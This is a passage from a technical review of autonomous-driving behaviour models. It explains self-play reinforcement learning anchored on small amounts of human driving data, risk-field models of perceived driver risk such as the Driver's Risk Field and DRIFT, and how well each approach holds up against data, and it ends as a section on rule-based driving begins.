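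When Sisask and colleagues tried a similar approach with networks a tenth the size and much less practice, their policies scored about 30 out of 100 on a CARLA benchmark where GIGAFLOW scored 93. Some failures came from gaps in the reward. The simulated stop line at a red light covered only the lane entering the junction, so cars sometimes went around it through the oncoming lane. This explained about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers examined.

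Their policies also ran stop signs, which the researchers had chosen to treat as give-way signs. In 62% of 117 violations, the car had no other road users to respond to, as when a human driver makes a rolling stop at an empty junction. In another 14%, failing to stop created a dangerous situation. A penalty for failing to give way might have helped, but Sisask and colleagues have not found a general method for a program to decide whether a car gave way.

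### Adding half an hour of human driving

In June 2026 Cornelisse, who had earlier criticised the Waymo realism score, and several colleagues published a remedy that needs fewer resources in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. The reward is +1 when a road user comes within 2 m of its destination, −1 when it collides or leaves the road, and 0 otherwise. They also use human data to clone a policy, which they call the anchor, and penalise road users for driving differently from it.

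They first trained the anchor by behaviour cloning on 200 scenes of 9 s each from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, 30 minutes in all. They copied only the driver of the recording car, because its track is the cleanest. They made other anchors from 10 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours of driving. They then froze the anchor and trained a new policy from scratch in self-play to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{o\sim\rho_{\pi_\theta}}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o)\big)\right]$$

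The parts are as follows:

- $\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o)$ is the set of probabilities the new policy gives to its possible actions when it observes $o$, and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. $\tau(\cdot\mid o)$ is the anchor's set of probabilities for the same observation.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}$ is the loss from proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Minimising it makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected, and the algorithm limits how far the policy can move in one update.
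- $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart.
- $\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\rho_{\pi_\theta}}$ is an average over the situations that the new policy reaches in its own driving.
- $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and was 0.075.

The divergence is the sum over all actions $a$ of $\tau(a)\ln(\tau(a)/\pi(a))$. Suppose that at a narrow gap the anchor assigns probability 0.7 to waiting and 0.3 to going, while the policy assigns 0.1 to waiting and 0.9 to going. The divergence is 0.7 × ln 7 + 0.3 × ln(1/3) = 1.03, and multiplying by 0.075 gives a penalty of 0.077. If the policy changes to assign 0.5 to each action, the penalty falls to 0.006.

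Even a penalty this small can lead the cars to follow a human convention when the alternatives earn the same reward. For example, when two cars meet head-on, passing on the left and passing on the right both earn +1. If copying the anchor would cause a crash, the reward can outweigh the penalty. Researchers had already used the same kind of penalty in the board game Diplomacy, where it produced agents that cooperated better with people.

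Because the average is taken over situations the policy itself reaches, the policy also gets guidance after its own mistakes, which plain cloning doesn't provide. DAgger does this too, but its guidance comes from a human expert instead of the anchor. The anchor drives poorly. Among replayed traffic, the 30-minute version reached its destination without a collision or leaving the road in only 37% of drives.

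Self-play ran for 20 billion steps, about 63 years of driving, and all the training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. The policy controlled the pedestrians and cyclists as well as the cars, so it could not learn human habits from replayed movements. Its published inputs cover the car itself, nearby road users, and road edges, lines and lanes, but not traffic lights or stop signs, so it had no direct way to learn to obey them.

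### Fewer and milder collisions

Cornelisse and colleagues tested the policies under log replay in 10,000 held-out scenes and compared them with SMART, an imitation model that predicts road users' movements one small step at a time. The strongest version of SMART was trained on the full Waymo dataset (52 days of driving, counting only the recording car) and then fine-tuned in closed loop. A clean arrival is a drive that reaches its destination without colliding or leaving the road.

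| Policy | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Clean arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
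| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Thirty minutes of human driving cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and more data made no clear difference. SMART has a low share of clean arrivals, but the collision columns give a fairer and more informative comparison, because SMART predicts traffic and isn't built to head for a given destination.

The anchor also made the car leave the road about twice as often, so with 30 minutes of data the share of clean arrivals hardly changed. Some of these departures may not be real driving errors. When the researchers replayed the human drivers' own actions through the simulator, rounded to the nearest available action, the car left the road in 1.2% of drives.

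Collisions also became milder. The study measured severity by the change in a car's velocity on impact. By its formula, if two cars of equal mass collide at a closing speed of 10 m/s, each car's velocity changes by 5.5 m/s. The risk of serious injury rises substantially above a change of 15 mph (6.7 m/s), and the share of collisions above that threshold fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. The largest change in velocity fell from 14.8 m/s to 7.4 m/s.

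These shares are based on few collisions. The study lists 213 at-fault collisions without human data and 62 with it, but one severe collision in 62 would be 1.6%, not 2.0%. The published percentages fit 20 severe collisions out of 86 without human data and one out of 51 with it. The improvement is still large, though the 2.0% could easily have been twice as high by chance.

Much of the change came from driving more slowly. Self-play alone finished a drive in 38 steps (3.8 s) on average, and the anchored policy took 64 (6.4 s). Each step of delay cut the value of a reward by 1%, so the reward for arriving was worth 68% of its full value after 38 steps and 53% after 64. A policy with no other guidance therefore rushes. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that human drivers satisfice, meaning they accept a good enough arrival time. In their videos, the anchored policy also leaves larger gaps,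 avoids cutting in and gives way more often at junctions.

### The most realistic policy was not the safest

SMART had the highest realism score at 0.755, followed by self-play with 30 minutes of human data at 0.725 and self-play alone at 0.680. But SMART caused more than twice as many collisions as self-play with human data, so choosing a driving policy by realism score would have favoured the less safe of the two.

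Adding the anchor to self-play raised realism and cut at-fault collisions at the same time, so the result doesn't show that driving like people makes a car less safe. SMART was trained in a completely different way from the other two. It learned to assign high probability to recorded behaviour, which is close to what the realism score measures, while the self-play policies lost reward for every crash. The result supports Cornelisse's earlier argument for measuring safety and human-likeness separately.

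The collision test is also biased, because a policy can do very well against replayed drivers partly by adapting to traffic that never reacts. Cornelisse and colleagues also trained policies directly against replayed traffic, without self-play. These caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of the replay tests, fewer than any policy in the table, but in 0.8–1.2% of drives when all the cars ran the same policy. The researchers leave open whether any of their results carry over to real roads.

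### Hard scenes and unexplained anchors

Because most of the 10,000 scenes involve little interaction, the researchers picked the 200 in which other road users' paths crossed the recording car's path most often, and ran each policy ten times in each. With between 30 minutes and 30 hours of human data, the anchored policies caused collisions in 2.1–2.8% of runs, compared with 4.9% for self-play alone. SMART caused them in 2.7%, so its disadvantage on this measure almost disappeared. The researchers write that the anchored policies keep the same margin over SMART in these scenes, but their table doesn't support this for at-fault collisions.

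Some of these collisions were practically unavoidable because a replayed vehicle cut in abruptly. The researchers think another cause is that difficult encounters are too rare in the short training scenes. They suggest giving the policy more practice in the scenes it finds hard, or making some simulated drivers blind, as GIGAFLOW does.

The method also used real traffic data beyond the 30 minutes: the simulator took its road layouts, starting positions and destinations from up to 50,000 recorded scenes. With the same 30-minute anchor but only 10 of these scenes, at-fault collisions rose from 0.7% to 14%. This information is easier to collect than complete recordings of human driving, but the method needs a lot of it.

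Nobody has fully explained how such a weak anchor helps so much. Ten minutes of human data gave a lower share of clean arrivals than no data, and increasing it from 30 minutes to 30 hours barely changed the at-fault rate. The realism score didn't improve beyond 30 minutes either, which the researchers take as a sign that the anchor's quality is the limit. They don't know which of the anchor's properties matter, though one candidate is how evenly it spreads probability over the possible actions.

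### SPACeR and its stronger anchor

*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) had already combined self-play with a much stronger anchor, CAT-K, which is a version of SMART with closed-loop fine-tuning and about 3.2 million parameters. CAT-K takes the whole scene as input, while the self-play policy has about 65,000 parameters and receives only what is near its own car. The policy trained for 1 billion steps, a twentieth as many as in the later study.

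SPACeR adds a reward for each action equal to the logarithm of the probability the anchor gives it, and separately penalises the divergence between the policy's probabilities and the anchor's. This divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\tau)$, runs in the opposite direction to the one Cornelisse and colleagues used. If the anchor gives 0.7 to waiting and 0.3 to going, a policy that always waits has a divergence of only ln(1/0.7) = 0.36. In the other direction, the divergence would be infinite, because the policy gives zero probability to going, which people sometimes do. SPACeR's penalty mainly discourages actions that people avoid, while the other also discourages dropping any action that people take.

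SPACeR scored 0.741 for realism, compared with 0.710 for plain self-play and 0.766 for CAT-K. Chang and colleagues report that it had fewer collisions and road departures than the imitation models, so here too the most realistic model wasn't the safest. SPACeR also simulated traffic about nine times as fast as SMART, which makes it useful for testing other planners.

In tests that switched parts of the method on and off, the divergence penalty accounted for nearly all of the gain in realism. The extra reward for probable actions added almost nothing. With the penalty in place, removing the reward for reaching a destination did not lower the score.

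A strong anchor was not essential. The self-play policy still reached about 0.73 with a reference model that had 0.3 million parameters and scored only 0.64. This fits the finding that 30 minutes of driving is enough. But Chang and colleagues also tested an earlier method with a simple cloned anchor, much like the one in the later study, and it scored only 0.716. The later study's simple anchor may have done better because of its 20 billion steps of practice, but that study also differed in its simulator, the direction of the penalty and the road users it controlled.

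*TerraZero* (2026) objects that the earlier method ties a policy to recorded behaviour, whereas self-play could explore freely beyond it. It objects to SPACeR only because developers have to maintain a separate reference model. Being tied to recorded behaviour is a drawback if people's habits are poor, though Cornelisse and colleagues' policies drove far better than their anchors. Most of this research has another limitation. According to *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), all earlier self-play results came from policies that received a description of the scene instead of camera images. In a real car, perception would sometimes miss or misplace a road user.

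### Driving in new cities without demonstrations

Human data from one city can also help a policy learn to drive in another. Wang and colleagues trained a policy to imitate drivers in Boston, then adapted it to Singapore, where traffic keeps left, without using any recordings of driving there. Their method, NOMAD, builds a simulator from Singapore's lane map, speed limits and typical traffic density. A program places cars on the map and gives them destinations. The Boston policy then practises in the simulator through self-play, with a simple reward and a penalty for departing from its original behaviour.

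Before this practice, the Boston policy reached its destination in 42% of the Singapore tests, with a realism score of 0.679. Afterwards, the best versions reached it in 87–94% of tests, with realism scores between 0.757 and 0.770. A policy cloned from 3,200 Singapore scenes reached it in only 55%, with a score of 0.701. Most of the improvement from practice came from staying on the road, as failures that involved leaving it fell from 36.0% of drives to 0.9%.

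Both the anchor and the local map were necessary. Self-play in Singapore without the Boston policy produced almost perfect arrival rates but less realistic driving, especially in speed and acceleration. Extra self-play in Boston helped much less than self-play on the Singapore map. Adding human recordings from Singapore improved the results only modestly.

The map shows which side of the road to use because it includes the direction of traffic. In one test of the reverse transfer, from Singapore to Boston, a car running the original policy drifted to the left and hit another car head-on after 3.6 s. After practice on the Boston map, the cars kept right and all reached their destinations.

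A map can't show local driving customs, such as how small a gap drivers will accept or when they let someone in. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and their main tests could easily miss the problems it causes because the adapted policy controlled every moving vehicle. Cars that all follow Boston's customs could merge smoothly with one another in Singapore and still misjudge local drivers.

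## Risk-field models: keeping perceived risk below a limit

Risk-field models represent the discomfort a driver feels, for example beside a parked van, as a number. A program continuously recalculates this number and steers and brakes to keep it below a limit.

### What drivers try to control

In 1938 the psychologists James Gibson and Laurence Crooks proposed that drivers perceive a "field of safe travel", the set of all paths the car could take unimpeded. On the street with the van, the field narrows beside the van and widens beyond it. The theory describes what drivers pay attention to, but it can't predict how much they will slow down.

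Later theories added a motive for drivers' behaviour. According to Gerald Wilde's risk homeostasis theory of 1982, drivers keep the risk they perceive at a target level, as a thermostat keeps a temperature. If a road becomes safer, they drive faster until the risk feels the same as before. Ray Fuller later proposed a similar theory in which drivers regulate the difficulty of the driving task.

Risto Näätänen and Heikki Summala suggested in 1976 that drivers react only when perceived risk rises above a threshold, and accept any speed or position that keeps it below. They defined perceived risk as the driver's subjective probability of an event multiplied by its consequence.

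To see the difference between a threshold and a target, suppose the risk in a lane is $10y^2$, where $y$ is the car's distance from the lane's centre in metres. A car 0.2 m off centre has a risk of 0.4. A driver with a threshold of 2.5 accepts this risk and corrects only when the car is more than 0.5 m off centre. A driver with a target of 2.5 finds the risk too low and speeds up or moves outwards. A driver who minimises risk always steers back to the centre.

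A driver who accepts any plan that keeps perceived risk below a threshold is satisficing, a word the economist Herbert Simon made from "satisfy" and "suffice". Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions*, point out that a threshold also saves mental effort, because drivers need to rethink a plan only when it no longer feels safe enough.

Kolekar and colleagues reject homeostasis, arguing that a model with a target level will always follow a reference path, such as the centre line. That criticism fits a risk-minimising model better, but both kinds of model correct the car's position when a real driver would leave it alone. This matters for lane-keeping aids that turn the steering wheel, because an aid that always steers to the centre line will push against a driver who is content to be slightly to one side.

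### Measuring where drivers expect to be

The Driver's Risk Field began with a simulator experiment, which Kolekar (2021) describes in the Delft doctoral thesis *Driver's risk field*. Eight people each drove towards 308 identical obstacles, which appeared at 77 positions ahead of the car. Kolekar recorded how far they turned the wheel and asked how much steering they thought they needed. Since hitting any obstacle would have been equally bad, any difference in how strongly people reacted had to come from how likely they thought they were to reach that position.

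Only 7 of the 77 positions were in the car's path, but all eight people also steered away from obstacles that the car would have missed. Their reactions were weaker when the obstacles appeared further ahead or further to the side.

Kolekar's explanation is that drivers allow for their own errors. They can't judge their speed exactly, steer perfectly or know precisely where the car will be in three seconds, so they treat the space beside their path as somewhere they might end up. A train driver can pass a platform at speed with only centimetres to spare because the rails remove the sideways uncertainty.

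The experiment covered one speed on a straight road. How the field changes with speed and steering is an assumption that Kolekar says still needs testing.

### Building the field

The first step is to predict the car's path. The model assumes that the driver will hold the steering still, so the car will follow an arc of radius

$$R = \frac{L}{\tan\delta}$$

where $L$ is the distance between the front and rear axles and $\delta$ is the steering angle. With $L$ = 2.7 m and an angle of 1.5°, the radius is about 103 m.

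The field is a ridge along this arc. Its height at a distance $s$ along the arc is

$$a(s) = p\,(s - v\,t_{\text{la}})^2$$

where $v$ is the car's speed, $t_{\text{la}}$ is the time the driver looks ahead and $p$ sets how steeply the ridge rises towards the car. The height falls to zero at $s = v\,t_{\text{la}}$, where the field ends. Kolekar and colleagues' fitted values were $p$ = 0.0064 and $t_{\text{la}}$ = 3.5 s. At 10 m/s the field is therefore 35 m long, and its height at the car is 0.0064 × 35² = 7.84. At 20 m/s it is 70 m long and its height at the car is 31.36. Doubling the speed doubles the length and quadruples the height.

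Across the path, the ridge has the bell shape of a Gaussian curve. At a sideways distance $d$ from the arc, the field's value is

$$z = a(s)\,\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \sigma = (m + k|\delta|)\,s + c$$

The width $\sigma$ starts at $c$, a quarter of the car's width, so that nearly all of the curve fits within the car's sides at the bumper. It grows with distance at a rate of $m$ plus an amount that depends on how far the driver has turned the wheel. The added amount reflects the finding that people steer less accurately when they steer more.

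The constant $k$ can differ between the two sides of the arc. In the fitted model, it was 0 on the inside of a bend and 1.38 on the outside. On the 103 m bend, 30 m ahead of the car, $\sigma$ is about 0.5 m on the inside and 1.6 m on the outside (taking $\delta$ in radians). The field extends past the outer edge of the lane, so the car moves inwards to reduce the risk and cuts the corner as people do.

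The model also needs a cost map, which assigns each point on a grid of the surroundings a cost for how bad it would be to be there. Kolekar and colleagues set the cost to 0 in the car's own lane and 500 outside the lane boundary. By fitting, they obtained 2,500 for another car and 3.5 for an overtaking lane. They assumed that an oncoming lane was four times as bad as an overtaking lane.

Perceived risk is the sum, over all grid points, of the cost multiplied by the field's value:

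$$C = \sum_{x,y} \text{cost}(x,y)\; z(x,y)$$

For example, a point on a parked car might be 15 m ahead and 1.5 m to the side of a straight path. At 10 m/s, the field's value there is 0.037, so the point adds 0.037 × 2,500, or about 92, to the risk. At 20 m/s, the same point adds about 700. The parked car covers many such points, and the model adds up their contributions.

Kolekar and colleagues describe the field as the driver's belief about the probability of being at each position, but it isn't a probability distribution, because its total grows about eightfold when the speed doubles instead of staying at 1. The size of $C$ also depends on the costs used and how fine the grid is, so a risk value can't be interpreted without knowing both. The limits in the original study were 3,000 and 5,200, while Du and colleagues, who used the same model to control simulated traffic, counted driving as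 aggressive only when the risk exceeded 100,000.

### From risk to steering and speed

The controller compares the current risk $C$ with a limit, and the current speed with the speed the driver would choose on an open road. That gives four cases:

- **Risk below the limit, speed too low.** The car speeds up by a fixed fraction of the shortfall at each step and steers to stay parallel to the road. With the "normal" settings, the fraction is 0.14 and the desired speed is 21.6 m/s, so a car doing 15 m/s gains 0.14 × 6.6 = 0.9 m/s.
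- **Risk above the limit, speed too low.** The program searches for the steering angle with the least risk. If steering alone can bring the risk under the limit, the car steers just enough to do so and keeps accelerating. If it can't, the car uses the least risky angle and slows down.
- **Risk below the limit, speed too high.** The car slows towards the desired speed and stays parallel to the road.
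- **Risk above the limit, speed too high.** The car takes the least risky angle and slows down for both reasons. At 24 m/s, with a risk of 9,000 and a limit of 3,000, it loses 0.9 m/s because of the risk and 0.3 m/s because of the speed.

The second case makes the car accept a steering angle whose risk is low enough. If it always took the least risky angle, it would return to the middle of the lane after every correction.

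On the street with the van, the car first moves out far enough to bring the risk under the limit without slowing. The oncoming car then raises the risk on the other side of the road too. When no steering angle keeps the risk under the limit, the car has to slow down.

The published formula for that last situation makes the car slow down in proportion to the risk that steering removes, so a car that can't reduce its risk by steering wouldn't slow down at all. But in the simulations, the car did slow between two rows of parked cars, where steering couldn't help, so the program probably used a different formula.

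### One volunteer and seven situations

To find realistic settings, Kolekar and colleagues had one 25-year-old man drive a simulated track 20 times, half the runs at his normal pace and half faster. They chose the settings that best reproduced his steering, speed and position on part of the track. For the "sport" version they changed only the risk limit (from 3,000 to 5,200), the desired speed and how briskly the car accelerated. The model's speed and position mostly stayed within two standard deviations of his average. The researchers call this check necessary but not sufficient.

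They then compared the model with published studies of other drivers in seven situations.

| Situation | What they simulated | Trend shared by people and the model |
|---|---|---|
| Bends | Radius of 100 to 400 m | Slower, with more corner-cutting, on tighter bends |
| Lane width | 2.5 to 4 m | Faster, with more sideways wandering, in wider lanes |
| Obstacle | Parked car blocking 0.9 or 1.4 m of a 3.5 m lane | Moving away and slowing down |
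| Roadside | Parked cars outside the lane, on one side or both | Moving away from a single row; slower between two rows |
| Following | Car ahead at 12.5 or 15 m/s | Nearly constant time headway; harder braking at higher approach speeds |
| Overtaking | Slower car at 7.5 or 10 m/s | Longer manoeuvre, begun at a larger time to collision, when the other car is faster |
| Oncoming traffic | Lanes 2 m wide | Moving away from the other car |

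Covering all of this with one set of equations is impressive, since earlier models mostly dealt with a single situation each. But Kolekar acknowledges that the comparison covers only the direction of each trend, with no statistical test of how closely the model matched people. Several situations had just two settings, and in each of these the model had an even chance of getting the direction right by luck.

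Some trends also follow directly from the design. Headway stays nearly constant because the field's length is proportional to speed, and the model cuts corners because the field is wider on its outer side. Kolekar and colleagues say that the model would lose these behaviours without those features. The results for lane width and for parked cars on one or both sides are better evidence for the general principle, because no part of the equations was written for them. Oncoming traffic is also a useful test, because the fitting data contained none. The model slowed down for it, but the evidence from human drivers is mixed. One road study found no significant change in speed, and another found a significant drop.

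The numbers matched less well than the trends. When following another car, for instance, the model kept a longer headway than the average driver.

### Comparing the number with the feeling

A model could drive like a person even if its risk value were unrelated to the risk people feel, so Kolekar ran a second study to test whether the two were related. It used eight professional test drivers and a self-driving Nissan Leaf on a test track in Japan. The track had bends, a van parked outside the lane and two right-angled junctions.

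The drivers first drove five laps themselves. For each part of the track, Kolekar calculated how much higher the risk would have been if the driver hadn't steered or hadn't slowed down, and compared this with what the driver did. The correlation was 0.69 for steering and 0.64 for slowing. Drivers tended to slow down earlier than the model predicted.

They then rode through twelve automated laps, saying aloud how they felt, and could take over at any time. Kolekar divided each lap into twelve sectors and counted a sector as risky if the driver took over or commented, for example, that the car was close to the kerb. In the bends, the share of risky sectors rose with the calculated risk along an S-shaped curve that fitted the data closely ($r^2$ = 0.98). The fit was weaker for the parked van ($r^2$ = 0.59). The S shape is consistent with a threshold, since drivers said little when the calculated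 risk was low and almost always reacted when it was high.

The 0.98 overstates how well the model predicts an individual reaction, because Kolekar fitted a curve with four adjustable constants to 14 averages taken from 855 sectors. The study also used different settings from the 2020 model, including a look-ahead of 3 s.

The junctions produced no high risk values, so Kolekar drew no conclusion from them. But five of the eight drivers took over or commented on risk at a junction when the calculated value was very low, which suggests they were worried about something the model left out.

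The study was also meant to compare different styles of automated driving, including the risk-field model's. Kolekar dropped that comparison because the car couldn't reproduce the planned trajectories on the track. The results support the risk value as a measure of unease but don't show how the model would drive a real car.

### Red lights and other things the field leaves out

The clearest failure in the simulations was that the car didn't return properly to its own lane after overtaking. Each grid point in the overtaking lane had a value of 3.5 in the cost map, compared with 500 outside the road, so the model treated the two lanes almost as one wide road. The car moved back only until the risk dropped below the limit. Human drivers return to their lane mostly out of convention or because they are thinking about traffic that hasn't appeared yet, and the cost map includes neither. The model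 also can't speed up to overtake, because its target speed never exceeds its desired speed.

At a junction, the model would make the car speed up, because more open road lowers the risk. People slow down there in case someone comes from the side. A red light also has no effect on the model, because the light itself poses no risk of a harmful collision.

Kolekar and colleagues propose "tactical costs" to fix this. A designer could raise the cost of the whole junction, or put an imaginary barrier across the road that disappears when the light turns green. That would probably work, but the designer would be writing traffic rules in the form of obstacles. Somebody has to decide which junctions get a barrier, what cost to assign it and when it disappears, and the psychology of risk doesn't determine any of these choices.

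The field also extends only in front of the car, so a vehicle coming up from behind in the next lane has no effect on a lane change. The model treats the movements of other road users as certain. The 2021 version also ran too slowly to use while driving.

### Two drivers with different limits

In Kolekar and colleagues' simulations, the other vehicles drove at constant speed whatever the tested car did. Siebinga and colleagues extended the risk threshold to two cars merging, where each driver's risk depends on the other's plans.

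In this model, each driver has a plan for the next four seconds and a belief about where the other car will be. The belief is a set of probability distributions, which the driver updates by watching how the other car moves. Perceived risk is the probability that the two cars will collide if the driver sticks to the plan. The driver makes a new plan only when this probability exceeds a personal limit.

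Suppose two cars approach a merge point level with each other, one driver with a risk limit of 0.2 and the other with a limit of 0.5. When the probability of a collision rises to 0.3, the first driver changes plan and brakes. This lowers the risk for both, so the second driver never has to react. The second driver goes first and looks aggressive, although neither driver decided who should have priority.

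Each new plan starts from the previous one, so a driver who is already braking will usually brake harder. The program tries a different strategy, such as accelerating to get ahead, only when adjusting the current plan can't reduce the risk enough. The simulations also produced realistic following gaps, though the model doesn't specify a distance or headway.

This is a plausible account of how drivers settle who goes first, and unlike standard game theory, it doesn't require them to calculate the best response to each other. But Siebinga and colleagues presented it as a demonstration and left a detailed comparison with human drivers for later work.

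### Fitting a field to each driver

Jensen, Luster and colleagues (2022), in *Mathematical Models of Human Drivers Using Artificial Risk Fields*, replaced the threshold with probabilities. Their driver considers 400 or so combinations of acceleration and turning, predicts where each would put the car a short time later, and chooses among them at random. The probability of an action $u$ is

$$P(u) \propto \exp\big(-\text{risk}(x') - \text{cost}(u)\big)$$

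where $x'$ is the predicted state of the car and the cost grows with harsh acceleration or turning. If two actions have totals of 1 and 2, the driver picks the better one 73% of the time and the worse one 27%. This driver has no level of risk that is good enough, but the randomness still produces variation like that of real drivers.

The risk has three parts: distance from the lane's centre, closeness to an obstacle and departure from the target speed. Each part has a weight, as do the two costs. Because the weights only multiply fixed quantities, the fitting problem is convex, so a program can reliably find the best overall fit, which Kolekar and colleagues' grid search cannot guarantee.

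Six engineering students drove a 4.8 km simulated course at night, using only their weaker hand and avoiding four tyres on the road. Jensen and colleagues fitted the model to how each student passed the first two tyres, then used it to predict the path around the other two. The positions it predicted 20 seconds ahead were typically 0.8 m from the student's path, and 1.5 m at worst.

These numbers look very good, but they measure only the distance to the line the student drove along, not whether the car was at the right point on it at the right time. The model predicted speed less well, with an average error of 2.5 m/s after 20 s. If such an error built up steadily in one direction, the car would be 25 m too far forward or back, which would matter a great deal in traffic. The students had been told to keep to about 20 m/s but mostly ignored the instruction, and the fitted weight on target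 speed was close to zero. Jensen and colleagues suspect that drivers choose their speed partly for reasons other than risk, such as confidence.

The obstacle term is also very narrow. It falls almost to zero 0.9 m from the tyre. If a car's centre were that far away, its side would be roughly touching the tyre. Predicting a student's path well therefore doesn't guarantee that a car driven by these equations would leave enough room.

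### Planning through predicted risk

*Hierarchical Learned Risk-Aware Planning Framework for Human Driving Modeling* (Ludlow, Lyu and Dolan, 2024) models uncertainty about what nearby vehicles will do, whereas the Driver's Risk Field models uncertainty about the driver's own car. A neural network predicts six possible futures for each nearby vehicle, such as changing lane to the left while slowing down, and gives each a probability. Every future adds risk around the vehicle's predicted position in proportion to that future's probability. This produces a separate risk map for each of the next few seconds.

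The planner lays a grid of points along the lanes and removes any point whose risk is above a limit. It then uses Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, to find the path with the lowest total risk. The limit rules out single dangerous moves, but the planner doesn't satisfice, because it minimises total risk over the remaining paths instead of accepting any of them. Raising the limit makes the simulated driver more aggressive. In one demonstration, a driver with a high limit weaves through a group of slower cars.

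Ludlow and colleagues used recordings of about 4,500 cars on two Californian motorways to learn how much risk drivers typically accept in each lane at different speeds. They added this to the function that the planner minimises, so that a driver who wants to go faster tends to move to a faster lane.

Ludlow and colleagues tested the planner on about 1,000 lane changes it hadn't learned from, letting it take over the recorded car two seconds before the driver changed lane. It moved to the same lane as the driver 81% of the time. Two neural networks built to predict lane changes had scored 86% and 91% on data from the same collection. They argue that their planner does more, because it generates whole trajectories and can vary its driving style.

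The 81% probably overstates the planner's performance. All the test cases were lane changes, so the test would not have penalised a planner that changed lane far too often. The researchers also chose a cautious, normal or aggressive version of the planner for each case based on how sharply the driver accelerated during that same lane change, which a planner on the road couldn't know in advance.

### DRIFT and risk that moves

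In most of these models, the program works out the risk afresh at every moment. If a lorry hides a car on a slip road, the hidden car contributes no risk until it comes into view. Wang, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, give the field a memory, treating risk somewhat like smoke that vehicles emit and the traffic carries along. The risk $R$ at each point changes according to

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial t} = \nabla\cdot(D\nabla R) - \nabla\cdot(\mathbf{v}R) + Q - \lambda R$$

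The terms on the right do the following:

- **Diffusion**, $\nabla\cdot(D\nabla R)$, spreads risk from high points to their surroundings, as uncertainty about a vehicle's position grows. The constant $D$ is three times as large in hidden areas, where a vehicle could be almost anywhere.
- **Advection**, $-\nabla\cdot(\mathbf{v}R)$, carries risk along with the traffic at velocity $\mathbf{v}$, so it reaches places ahead before the vehicles do.
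- **The source**, $Q$, adds new risk around visible vehicles, in areas hidden behind lorries and where lanes merge.
- **Decay**, $-\lambda R$, removes old risk. At the basic rate of 0.15 per second, risk without a source halves in about 4.6 s. The rate rises when a hidden area comes back into view, so that the field clears quickly if nothing was there.

For example, suppose traffic moves at 5 m/s along a row of 1 m cells. One cell has a risk of 2, the cell behind it has 3 and the cell ahead has 2. Advection brings in 5 × 3 and takes away 5 × 2, a gain of 5 per second. Diffusion adds 1 per second because the cell behind has more risk. If the source adds 0.5 per second and decay removes 0.15 × 2 = 0.3, the cell's risk rises by 6.2 per second. After one update of 0.05 s, it is about 2.3.

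Wang and colleagues tested DRIFT on drone recordings of German motorway ramps, roundabouts and junctions. In 89% of recorded lane changes, the driver moved to a point where DRIFT's risk was lower. The figure was 82% for RiskNet and 78% for EDRF, which also change over time, and between 62% and 71% for three fields without memory. DRIFT's risk rose above its warning level 0.62 s before a hazardous event on average, compared with 0.36 s for RiskNet. When they added the terms one at a time, most of the early warning came from advection.

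The 89% means that drivers who change lane usually move to one where the field gives a lower risk. It leaves out drivers who stayed where they were although the next lane had lower risk, and there could be many of them. It also can't show that the drivers moved because of risk. Someone stuck behind a lorry may change lane to go faster, and the next lane will often have lower risk anyway.

Wang and colleagues devised this measure and most of the others for the same paper. They also report that hidden areas increased near-collisions by 1.4% with DRIFT and by 3.5% with RiskNet. Those figures come from artificial scenarios, and the paper doesn't describe the planner that would have used either field to control the car, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the field.

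### Perceived risk and actual danger

A limit on perceived risk isn't a limit on the chance of a crash. None of these studies estimated how often a car would crash with a risk limit of 3,000, or how much more often with a limit of 5,200. In Kolekar and colleagues' simulations, the car steered and braked successfully around parked cars, but no other vehicle did anything unexpected, so the results are evidence of competence only in easy conditions.

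Human-like behaviour can also be dangerous in a model that lacks the rest of a driver's knowledge. On the narrow rural road, the model drove about half a metre towards the middle when nothing was coming, because the empty oncoming lane added less to its risk estimate than the verge did. People do this too, but they usually move back before a blind bend. The Driver's Risk Field has no term for traffic that is out of sight, so the model doesn't move back until the other car appears. DRIFT's source term for hidden areas addresses this kind of problem, although Wang and colleagues designed it for areas behind large vehicles.

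Kolekar defends imitating human drivers by arguing that an alert person is among the safest drivers available, and noted in 2021 that companies were struggling to prove their cars were any safer. Waymo's crash rates have since weakened the second point. The first is reasonable, but it supports copying alert and careful drivers, whereas a model fitted to one volunteer in a simulator reproduces whatever that person found comfortable.

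The risk value may be more useful for checking a planner than for replacing one. Kolekar suggests using it to monitor an automated car's trajectories and adjust or reject those that score too high. The test-track results support this for bends and, less strongly, for parked vehicles, where high values usually meant the person in the car was uneasy. A low value is much less informative, since several drivers at the junctions were uneasy when calculated risk was close to its minimum.

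## Driving by predefined rules

With a risk field, a designer has to put an imaginary barrier across the road to make a car stop at a red light. In a predefined-rule model, the designer can write the instruction directly: if the light is red, stop before the line. Engineers use the word "rule" for four different things, though:

- a formula that gives a number, such as how hard to brake behind a slower vehicle
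- a state machine, which lists manoeuvres and the conditions for switching from one to another
- a safety constraint, which forbids some actions and leaves the choice among the others open
- a priority order, which settles what the car gives up when it can't meet all its goals

A single planner can use several of these.

### A formula for following the vehicle ahead

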